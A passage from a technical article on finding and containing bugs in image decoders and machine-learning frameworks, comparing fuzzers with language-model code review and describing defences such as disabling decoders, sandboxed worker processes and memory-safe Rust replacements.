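Other bugs take too long for fuzzers to trigger, because fuzzers often stop a run after a few milliseconds. Poppler counts how many parts of the program are using an object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion additions it wrapped round to zero and Poppler could free an object still in use. Kevin Backhouse of GitHub wrote a file that triggered this, but at roughly 100,000 additions per second, Poppler needed 12 hours to process it.

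A 12-hour attack is unrealistic against most services, but a ten-second attack may be realistic. GitHub notes that even a few seconds exceeds the usual fuzzing time limits. It knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for either kind of bug and recommends static analysis (automated examination of the source code), symbolic execution or manual review.

A tester who already suspects a counter can make its overflow easier to reach by building the program with a smaller counter. With an 8-bit reference counter in Poppler, for example, the overflow would occur after 256 additions. The same change to FFmpeg's slice table would move the collision from slice 65,535 to slice 255. The tester then has to check that the bug also occurs at the normal size, because a real file may not be able to push the counter that far.

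### Why coverage says little about a model

A neural network runs nearly the same code for every picture, because each layer only multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, and the number of operations depends on the array's shape, which is the same for every picture. Xiao and colleagues concluded from their digit classifier that a coverage-guided fuzzer would not easily find even a simple division by zero in a model.

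Suppose a service scales a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit by dividing every pixel value by the difference between the brightest and darkest pixels. A blank image makes that difference zero and causes a division-by-zero error. An image in which 783 of the 784 pixels are equal is one change away from this error. But the fuzzer discards that image because it follows the same edges through the code as any other digit.

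A harness may also fail to report the error when it happens, because floating-point division by zero usually produces infinity or "not a number" instead of a crash. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for this division only if the tester turns that check on. A tester can more easily write a few extreme inputs by hand, such as a blank picture and one with the largest allowed values, and make the harness crash if the model's output contains "not a number". TensorFuzz can search for such outputs automatically.

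The code around a model often branches. An object detector, for example, usually removes overlapping boxes after the network has run, and the number of steps depends on the boxes. Ordinary coverage is useful for fuzzing such code, and the tester can skip the slow network by having the fuzzer generate the boxes.

### Fuzzing the functions of a framework

Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch provide thousands of functions for building models. These functions branch on the type and shape of their arguments, so a fuzzer can test each one separately, but random arguments rarely pass the first checks. *ConFL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a call to one TensorFlow function with values that matched its documentation. The call still failed, with an error about a quantity that was not among the function's parameters.

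Three projects deal with this problem in different ways:

- IvySyn, from Brown University, mutates arguments according to their declared types and runs the C and C++ code directly. When it finds a crash, it writes a short Python program that tries to cause the same crash through the public interface. Liu and colleagues point out that this last step may fail if the bug is deep inside the framework.
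- ConFL reads the source code to work out what each function accepts, then calls the function from Python. It found 84 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, all with CVEs, of which 3 were critical and 13 high.
- FlashFuzz uses a language model to write a libFuzzer harness for each function. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, used it on 1,151 PyTorch and 662 TensorFlow functions and found 42 new bugs.

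A FlashFuzz harness turns the fuzzer's bytes into a tensor, a multidimensional array of numbers. The first byte selects the data type, the next gives the number of dimensions, and the following bytes give the size of each dimension and the values. Changing one byte can turn a 3 by 4 array into a 3 by 4 by 2 array. This lets an ordinary fuzzer explore shapes and types without built-in support for tensors.

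The harness also runs each function on both a CPU and a GPU and compares the results, a form of differential fuzzing that found 14 of the 42 bugs. Another bug was in a PyTorch function that lists combinations. When the fuzzer called it to list all groups of 10 from 11 numbers, with repeats allowed, PyTorch tried to build all 26 billion ordered sequences before filtering them down to 184,756 combinations, so the program ran out of memory or hung.

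For a service that only accepts pictures, most of these bugs matter less than a bug in the decoder. The service's programmers choose the functions and arguments, and an uploader controls only the pixel values. The risk is greater if the service runs models from strangers, because whoever writes a model file can choose both the functions and the shapes.

### What language models find by reading code

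A language model can read code, look for an assumption that might be wrong, and write a file to test it. In 2024, Google's BigSleep system found a memory error in the database engine SQLite that Google's researchers could not find by fuzzing, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the next vulnerabilities BigSleep found were mostly in open-source software such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick.

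By February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They gave it debuggers and fuzzers but no instructions on how to use them. On Ghostscript, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither worked. It then found an earlier security fix in the commit history, looked for other calls to the same function that lacked the new protection, and found one that was vulnerable.

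The model also failed with fuzzing on OpenSC, a program for smart cards, but found a buffer overflow by searching for C functions that often cause bugs. Existing fuzzers had rarely reached the faulty line because many conditions had to hold first.

In April, Anthropic's researchers described a larger search with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model first ranked each project's files by how likely they were to contain bugs, and separate copies then examined different files. Each copy ran the program to check suspected bugs, and AddressSanitizer confirmed the memory errors. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg found the H.264 bug and others, including some in the H.265 and AV1 decoders.

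The researchers also tested models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, running each once. They graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. The two older models never got above level 3. These projects had already gone through continuous fuzzing, which had missed many bugs.

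Fuzzing had already removed many of the bugs that it finds easily, so the bugs that remained were the ones that suit another method. This result therefore does not mean that a model would have beaten a fuzzer on the same code ten years ago. Anthropic, which sells the models it tested, also did not give a fuzzer an equal budget and new harnesses for comparison.

False alarms are less of a problem for memory errors than for other bugs. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that the model had to keep working until it triggered AddressSanitizer (*What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, 2026). Mozilla saw fewer than 15 false positives, and most of these occurred because the model had turned on a testing option or called a private function. A fuzzing harness that misuses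 an internal function causes false positives in the same way.

A single review can still miss a lot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a test in which the security firm Echo gave three models the same three Java and JavaScript packages. One model accounted for 100 of the 121 potential flaws, and all three agreed on only one. Each model ran just once, so some of the difference may be chance. Echo had not confirmed the findings with the projects' maintainers.

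### Project Zero's comparison

The most direct comparison is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), a study from Google's Project Zero. It counts the bug reports that two systems, Fuzzilli and BigSleep, produced from April to September 2026 for new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep uses a language model to review recent changes and write a test for each suspected bug.

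| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities with at least one fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

Whether BigSleep or Fuzzilli found more bugs depends on what counts as a bug, and the lead changes twice as the definition changes. BigSleep's first total included many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerabilities included duplicates that ClusterFuzz failed to recognise because their stack traces differed slightly. Groß calls the final result roughly a tie.

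Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. This probably understates how many bugs both systems could find, because once developers fix a bug that one system reported, the other can no longer report it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated the overlap at roughly 60%. Either figure leaves a substantial share of bugs that only one of the two systems could find, and Groß recommends using both.

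The exact numbers should not be applied to image decoders. Fuzzilli generates valid JavaScript programs, while most decoder fuzzers change bytes in the input. Many of V8's bugs also come from the way it optimises running code, which has no close equivalent in a JPEG library. Groß leaves other kinds of software to future work.

A team can still use this way of counting to compare a fuzzer with a model on its own decoder. It should give both the same new code, count fixed bugs instead of reports, and, before the developers fix the bugs, test whether each method can find the other's.

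### Comparisons on file parsers

The 40 known C and C++ vulnerabilities from the final of AIxCC, a US government competition for automated bug finding, are a closer match for a machine-learning pipeline. They come from projects that include the XML parser libxml2, the image library libavif and Wireshark, which reads captured network traffic. In *FuzzingBrain V2*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them to test a system that combines language models with two kinds of fuzzing. A background fuzzer explores the whole program. For each suspicious place in the code, a model writes inputs aimed at it, and a second fuzzer mutates the inputs that fail.

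| Version of the system | Bugs found, out of 40 | Hard bugs found, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36 | 9 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| Without the fuzzer aimed at suspicious places | 19 | 0 |

Adding the background fuzzer raised the number of bugs found by only one, but it cut the average successful search from 24 minutes to 12 on code changes and from 31 to 18 on whole programs. The version in the last row found its 19 bugs in about two minutes each, but unlike an ordinary fuzzer, it used some seeds written by a language model.

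One of the hard bugs shows why reading the code helps. A function that handled timestamps had an array of 60 elements and failed when the seconds field was 60, which happens only during a leap second. An earlier check accepted such times only on certain historical dates. The model tried different dates until the debugging tools showed that one had reached the function.

The test favoured the system in one respect. Sheng and colleagues told it which harness and sanitizer could expose each bug, whereas in a real campaign somebody has to write that harness first.

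*More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes how Team Atlanta, which won the AIxCC final, combined language-model agents with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, and found seven vulnerabilities that neither could find alone. The team explains that a model can build a valid ZIP archive with a chosen payload, and a fuzzer can quickly try millions of variations. The bugs it discusses include a path traversal in Apache ZooKeeper.

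None of these studies compares a fuzzer and a model with equal budgets on a range of image decoders. Old bugs also make poor tests for new models because, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues warn, a model may have memorized a published vulnerability. A model that finds the libwebp bug today, for example, may have been trained on one of the many articles about it.

### Cost and division of labour

The published costs measure different things, so they do not settle which method is cheaper.

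| Search | Model fees | What it found | What the fees leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues | About $10,000 | Several important vulnerabilities | Human review of the findings |
| 40 AIxCC bugs, by Sheng and colleagues | $1,786 | 36 known bugs | Finding the right harness and sanitizer |
| Three packages, in Echo's test | $22 to $303 per model | 42 findings that passed an automated test, some possibly duplicates | Confirmation by maintainers |

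The second row works out at about $50 per bug, but slightly more than half the money went on the four bugs the system failed to find. Similarly, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report that the run that found a bug in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of a thousand runs would succeed, and together they cost almost $20,000. Fuzzing has the same problem, since most of its runs find nothing. Groß does not give a cost per bug for V8, because Google had not tuned either system for it.

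Fuzzing has some advantages that do not depend on price. Every crash comes with an input file that developers can usually rerun to understand the bug and check the fix. Fuzzing also works without a theory of where a bug might be. A coverage report shows which code the fuzzer tested, whereas a model's review of the code leaves no equally clear record of what it covered. Once someone has written the harness, the fuzzer can run after every code change. In Groß's study, Fuzzilli usually started testing new V8 code within a few hours, while BigSleep ran once a day.

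That last advantage may shrink, because Mozilla also plans to have its model scan each change to Firefox. A model works better than fuzzing when a bug depends on a rare state that coverage does not guide the fuzzer toward, as in CGIF, or when no harness exists. It can also find errors that cause no crash, such as a model loader that unintentionally runs code from a pickle file, although these are harder to confirm.

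Model review also speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities. Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Project Zero warns that language models also help attackers and make it more likely that several people will find the same bug before a fix is released.

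It makes sense for a company with its own decoder to set up fuzzing first, because confirming a model's findings requires the same harness and sanitizer build. The company can then have a model review the size calculations, the encoders and any code the coverage report shows as untested.

Developers can also use each bug that the model finds to improve the fuzzer. matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, argues that developers should treat a missed bug as a bug in the fuzzer, and that before fixing the code they should change the fuzzer until it can find that bug and similar ones. In the article's example, Rust's library for searching text returned the wrong match for one pattern. Another developer's fuzzer had missed the error because it had no correct answer to compare the result with. matklad wrote a new fuzzer for the old version of the library, and it found that error and a second one. matklad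 admits that this is weak evidence, because anyone who knows what the bug looks like can design a fuzzer to find it.

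## Protecting a pipeline whose parsers still have bugs

No search finds every bug, and a fix may take months to reach a server or never reach it, as happened with Discourse and the libheif fix. A team can also take measures that don't depend on knowing where the bugs are. These are listed below in roughly the order a team would apply them.

### Removing decoders

Removing a decoder from a server prevents attackers from exploiting its bugs there. For MagicYUV, JFrog recommends running `ffmpeg -decoders` to check for the decoder and, if an upgrade has to wait, rebuilding FFmpeg with `--disable-decoder=magicyuv`. JFrog found the decoder in the standard packages of Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, Arch and Alpine, so most servers with FFmpeg probably had it.

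Removing one decoder at a time helps mainly against bugs that somebody has already published. It is safer to start with none and add the few that the service needs:

```
./configure --disable-decoders --enable-decoder=h264 --enable-decoder=aac
```

FFmpeg has similar options for the code that reads container formats such as AVI.

Hacktron also recommends turning off HEIF and AVIF decoding for untrusted files wherever the service doesn't need it. Since libraries choose decoders by a file's content, a service that uses Pillow should restrict the permitted formats instead of rejecting filenames ending in .heic. Pillow's threat model also recommends checking the registered formats at startup, since another package may have added some. The Dynamo framework rejects all images, video and audio unless the operator enables them, according to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*.

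Removing rarely used decoders means that users with unusual files get an error and the team has to maintain its own build. Rebuilding the system's FFmpeg also doesn't change the copy inside the OpenCV package. The main weakness is that the remaining decoders have bugs too. Most image services have to accept WebP, for example, so removing other decoders would not have protected them from the libwebp bug of 2023.

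Refusing a format is easier before anyone relies on it. Firefox has had experimental support for the image format JPEG XL since 2021, but its developers worried about adding 100,000 lines of multithreaded C++. According to Mozilla's *Intent to Ship*, they promised to ship the format if Google Research wrote a fast, compact decoder in Rust. Google Research did, and Firefox is now adopting it.

### Filtering files with a second decoder

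Stevens and colleagues suggested opening every image with Pillow first and rejecting it if Pillow reports an error. Of their 3,197 files that crashed OpenCV, Pillow let through only 7, and Flickr's image software let through 6. Pillow's rate is 0.22%, although the paper gives 0.0022%, probably because somebody added a percent sign to the fraction without multiplying it by 100.

An attacker would get past the filter much more easily than these figures suggest. The fuzzer searched for crashes in OpenCV and did not select for files that Pillow accepts, whereas an attacker can test files on a private copy of Pillow and needs only one that passes. The wrongly rendered face also passed. The paper doesn't report how many harmless photographs the filter would reject.

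The filter is itself a parser, so a malicious file can attack Pillow before it reaches OpenCV. The published code catches Python exceptions, but a memory error in one of Pillow's C libraries can end the process. Once Pillow has decoded a picture, the service could use those pixels instead of decoding the file again.

WhatsApp has a more robust filter. In 2015, researchers disclosed Stagefright, a flaw in Android's media code that WhatsApp could not fix itself. Meta (2026) explains that WhatsApp changed its own MP4 library to detect files that broke the standard and might trigger the flaw. This protected users sooner than waiting for Android updates would have. But the library was written in C++ and ran automatically on untrusted downloads, so the developers later wrote a Rust version and used differential fuzzing to check that the two behaved the same. They replaced 160,000 lines of C++,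 not counting tests, with 90,000 lines of Rust, including tests. The new version was faster and used less memory.

Meta acknowledges that format checks will not stop every attack. For example, according to libpng's website, the libpng bug CVE-2025-66293 affects valid PNG files, so a filter that only enforces the PNG standard would let them through.

### Decoding in a separate process

A bug in a decoder does much less damage if the decoder runs by itself. The service starts a worker process that has no network access, passwords or keys, and limits its memory and running time. The worker receives the bytes of one file and returns a width, a height and the pixels. The model server then checks the reply:

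```python
width, height = struct.unpack("<II", read_exactly(pipe, 8))
if not (0 < width <= 20_000 and 0 < height <= 20_000
        and width * height <= 50_000_000):
    raise ValueError("impossible image size")
pixels = read_exactly(pipe, width * height * 3)
image = np.frombuffer(pixels, np.uint8).reshape(height, width, 3)
```

Here `read_exactly` is a helper that raises an error if the worker sends too few bytes or takes too long. The server calculates the number of bytes itself and never parses a complicated format.

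The queues and process pools in Python's standard library can defeat the separation between the worker and the model server, because they send objects between processes as pickle data. An attacker who took over the worker could reply with a malicious pickle and run code in the model server.

| What the file does | Everything in one process | Decoder in its own worker |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over the decoder | The attacker controls the model server and its keys | The attacker controls one worker and the pixels it returns |
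| Makes the decoder read stray memory | The picture may contain other users' data | The picture may contain whatever is in the worker's memory |
| Triggers an endless loop | The server may hang | The worker is busy until the time limit |
| Makes the decoder render the picture wrongly | Wrong prediction | Wrong prediction |

The second row is a good reason to use a new worker for each picture, or at least for each user. Hacktron recommends short-lived sandboxes and warns that even a failed takeover may reveal other users' data or environment variables. Some of its attacks succeeded only after thousands of uploads, so a service that blocks an account after a few worker crashes could stop such an attack early.

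Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* applies the same principle to models. Developers must either sandbox the model or convert complex input formats into safe ones before the input reaches the model's process. The guidelines also recommend validating the input's size and format. They treat a model's output as untrusted if an attacker controls any of its input.

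GNOME, the Linux desktop, has deployed separate decoding widely. Its image library, glycin, runs decoders in sandboxes, and most of the decoders are written in Rust. The older library, GdkPixbuf, can now use glycin internally, so existing programs benefit without any changes (GNOME, 2025). Distributions can also turn off GdkPixbuf's own PNG, TIFF, JPEG and GIF code at build time. Fedora, Arch and Ubuntu are among the distributions that have switched, according to *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium* (Shnatsel, 2026).

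How much time a separate worker process adds depends on the size of the pictures and how often the service starts a worker. In Shnatsel's benchmark, libpng decodes about 219 million pixels per second on a fast desktop processor, so a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels takes about 55 milliseconds. If the computer copies memory at 10 gigabytes per second, moving the 36 megabytes of pixels between processes adds 3.6 milliseconds, or about 7%. Shared memory can avoid the copy, but then the server must prevent the worker from changing the pixels after the check. Starting a worker may take longer than copying the pixels, so it helps to keep a few unused workers ready.

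A sandbox can also have holes, such as the driver flaw exploited in the Pixel 10 attack, so the worker should have access to as few drivers and system calls as possible.

### Replacing decoders with memory-safe ones

Chrome's switch to a PNG decoder written in Rust is the best-documented parser replacement. Chrome's developers follow a "Rule of Two", under which code may combine at most two of three things: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. A C++ decoder handles untrusted input in an unsafe language, so it needs a sandbox. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the performance overhead of sandboxing as one reason to move to Rust.

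In December 2024, the Rust decoder took 2.85% longer than the C++ one on more than 1,500 pictures from popular websites (Chromium, 2024). Rust can check arithmetic for overflow at run time, and the developers estimated that removing these checks everywhere would save at most 3.24%. Integer overflows are so common in decoders that the checks seem worth the extra time.

The decoder, image-png, has since become faster. Shnatsel compared it with other PNG libraries on 2,848 images.

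| Processor | image-png (Rust) | libpng (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 7950X | 411 million pixels per second | 219 million |
| Apple M4 | 388 million | 208 million |

The comparison overstates the benefit of Chrome's switch, because Chrome had combined libpng with its own faster version of zlib. Shnatsel, who writes for the project behind image-png, reports that Chrome's developers would not accept any loss of speed, compatibility or security. Chrome switched in version 139, in August 2025. *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) states the long-term goal of parsing all images in memory-safe code. *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the team had removed libpng from the browser it ships.

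libpng's maintainers fixed five vulnerabilities in November and December 2025, after the switch. It would be wrong to count all five as attacks that Chrome avoided. At least three are in a simplified interface that, as far as the maintainers know, no browser uses. One of the fixes also introduced a new bug, which libpng had to repair in 2026.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) covers a much larger body of code. It reports one memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The Rust estimate rests on a single bug in fairly new code, and neither number is specific to decoders. Still, the Rust code would need to contain thousands of undiscovered vulnerabilities to match the C and C++ rate.

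That one bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an AVIF image decoder. It was in code marked `unsafe`, where Rust lets the programmer bypass some checks. Android's developers fixed it before release. The memory allocator would also have made it harmless by placing inaccessible pages around large blocks, so a hardened allocator is worth using even with Rust. The Rust library image-png has no unsafe code of its own, according to docs.rs' *PNG Decoder/Encoder*, but OSS-Fuzz still tests it.

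Memory-safe code can still crash, hang or produce a wrong picture. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) used AI agents to search Rust projects and confirmed 63 findings by running the code, including two in Chromium's image processing. The findings include crashes, inputs that take far too long to process, and truncated integers that reach unsafe code.

A machine-learning team that replaces a decoder also has to retest its model, because even small differences in pixel values can change a prediction. Chromium's developers found values that differed by one in partly transparent pictures. The team would also have to connect the Rust library to its Python code. Replacing the riskiest decoder first is more realistic than replacing all of them.

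### Error messages and bundled libraries

A service should send clients a fixed message, such as "could not read this image", and keep the details in its own log under a reference number. In the vLLM attack, the full error message revealed a memory address. Switching to a fixed message takes little work, so a team can do it on the first day. Users get less help with damaged files, but support staff can use the reference number to look up the cause.

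Response times can leak information even when error text is hidden. vLLM can fetch images from URLs that users supply, and OSV describes how an attacker could use this to explore the operator's internal network through error messages or response times. The downloader should therefore run separately from the decoder and connect only to approved sites. vLLM's security guide gives the option `--allowed-media-domains` for restricting sites, and an earlier version recommends turning off redirects because they could lead from an approved site to a forbidden one.

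Updating is harder because a pipeline may contain several copies of the same library. A team should record every copy of each decoder, including those inside Python packages and container images, and rebuild when one changes. Sergei G points out that a fix to a dependency three levels down has no effect until every package in between publishes a new version. For the vLLM flaw, Red Hat lists no mitigation that meets its criteria, so upgrading is still the main remedy.

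Google's Chrome browser has more than 2,300 outside dependencies and ships about 1,700 of them. Its team used to rely on vulnerability databases to decide what to update, but in 2026 it began moving all the dependencies to automatic updates. This would bring in fixes that have no CVE, such as the one in libheif. A new release can also contain new bugs or malicious code, so each update still has to pass tests.

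### What the projects promise

Some projects leave protection to the operator. TensorFlow's security policy recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, because it treats models as programs and running an untrusted one as equivalent to running untrusted code. The same caution makes sense for PyTorch models saved as pickle files. PyTorch's restricted loading mode reduces the risk, but it should not be the only defence, since it could be bypassed until a fix in version 2.6.0.

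An older version of llama.cpp's policy also recommends a sandbox and tells operators not to use `llama-server`, the project's own web server, if they have to expose the program to an untrusted network. Under a later version, the project accepts private reports only on covered topics. In January 2026, the maintainers merged a change by ngxson (2026), in *security*, that narrowed what counts as a vulnerability. The project closed the first report from Tokarev and Itach the same month. A bug outside a project's policy can still harm a service, so operators should read the policy as a list of risks they need to handle themselves.

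### The captioning service

To protect the captioning service described earlier, the company would first remove all decoders except those for JPEG, WebP and its one brand of raw files, and check each upload's first bytes. It could skip the Pillow filter, because a separate worker protects the server better and Pillow may not read the raw format.

Each picture would then go to a new worker with a limit of five seconds and 50 million pixels. A second worker should make the thumbnail from the checked pixels. If the first worker made it, an attacker who had taken over that worker could return a malicious image file, which the service would send to other people's browsers.

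The company's own raw decoder is the best candidate for a rewrite in Rust, because nobody else tests it. The old C++ version would still be useful for differential fuzzing. Since an uploader can influence the caption the model generates, the website should display it as plain text, not HTML.

An attacker could still waste computing time. With eight workers and a five-second limit, 1.6 slow uploads per second would keep every worker busy, so the service also needs to limit how often each user can upload. Flaws in the kernel or in the web server that receives the uploads would remain, as would numerical errors in the model. If a decoder renders a photograph wrongly, the pixel array still has a valid size, and the model captions the wrong picture. Decoding every upload with a second, independent library would catch some of these cases but roughly double the computation needed for decoding.
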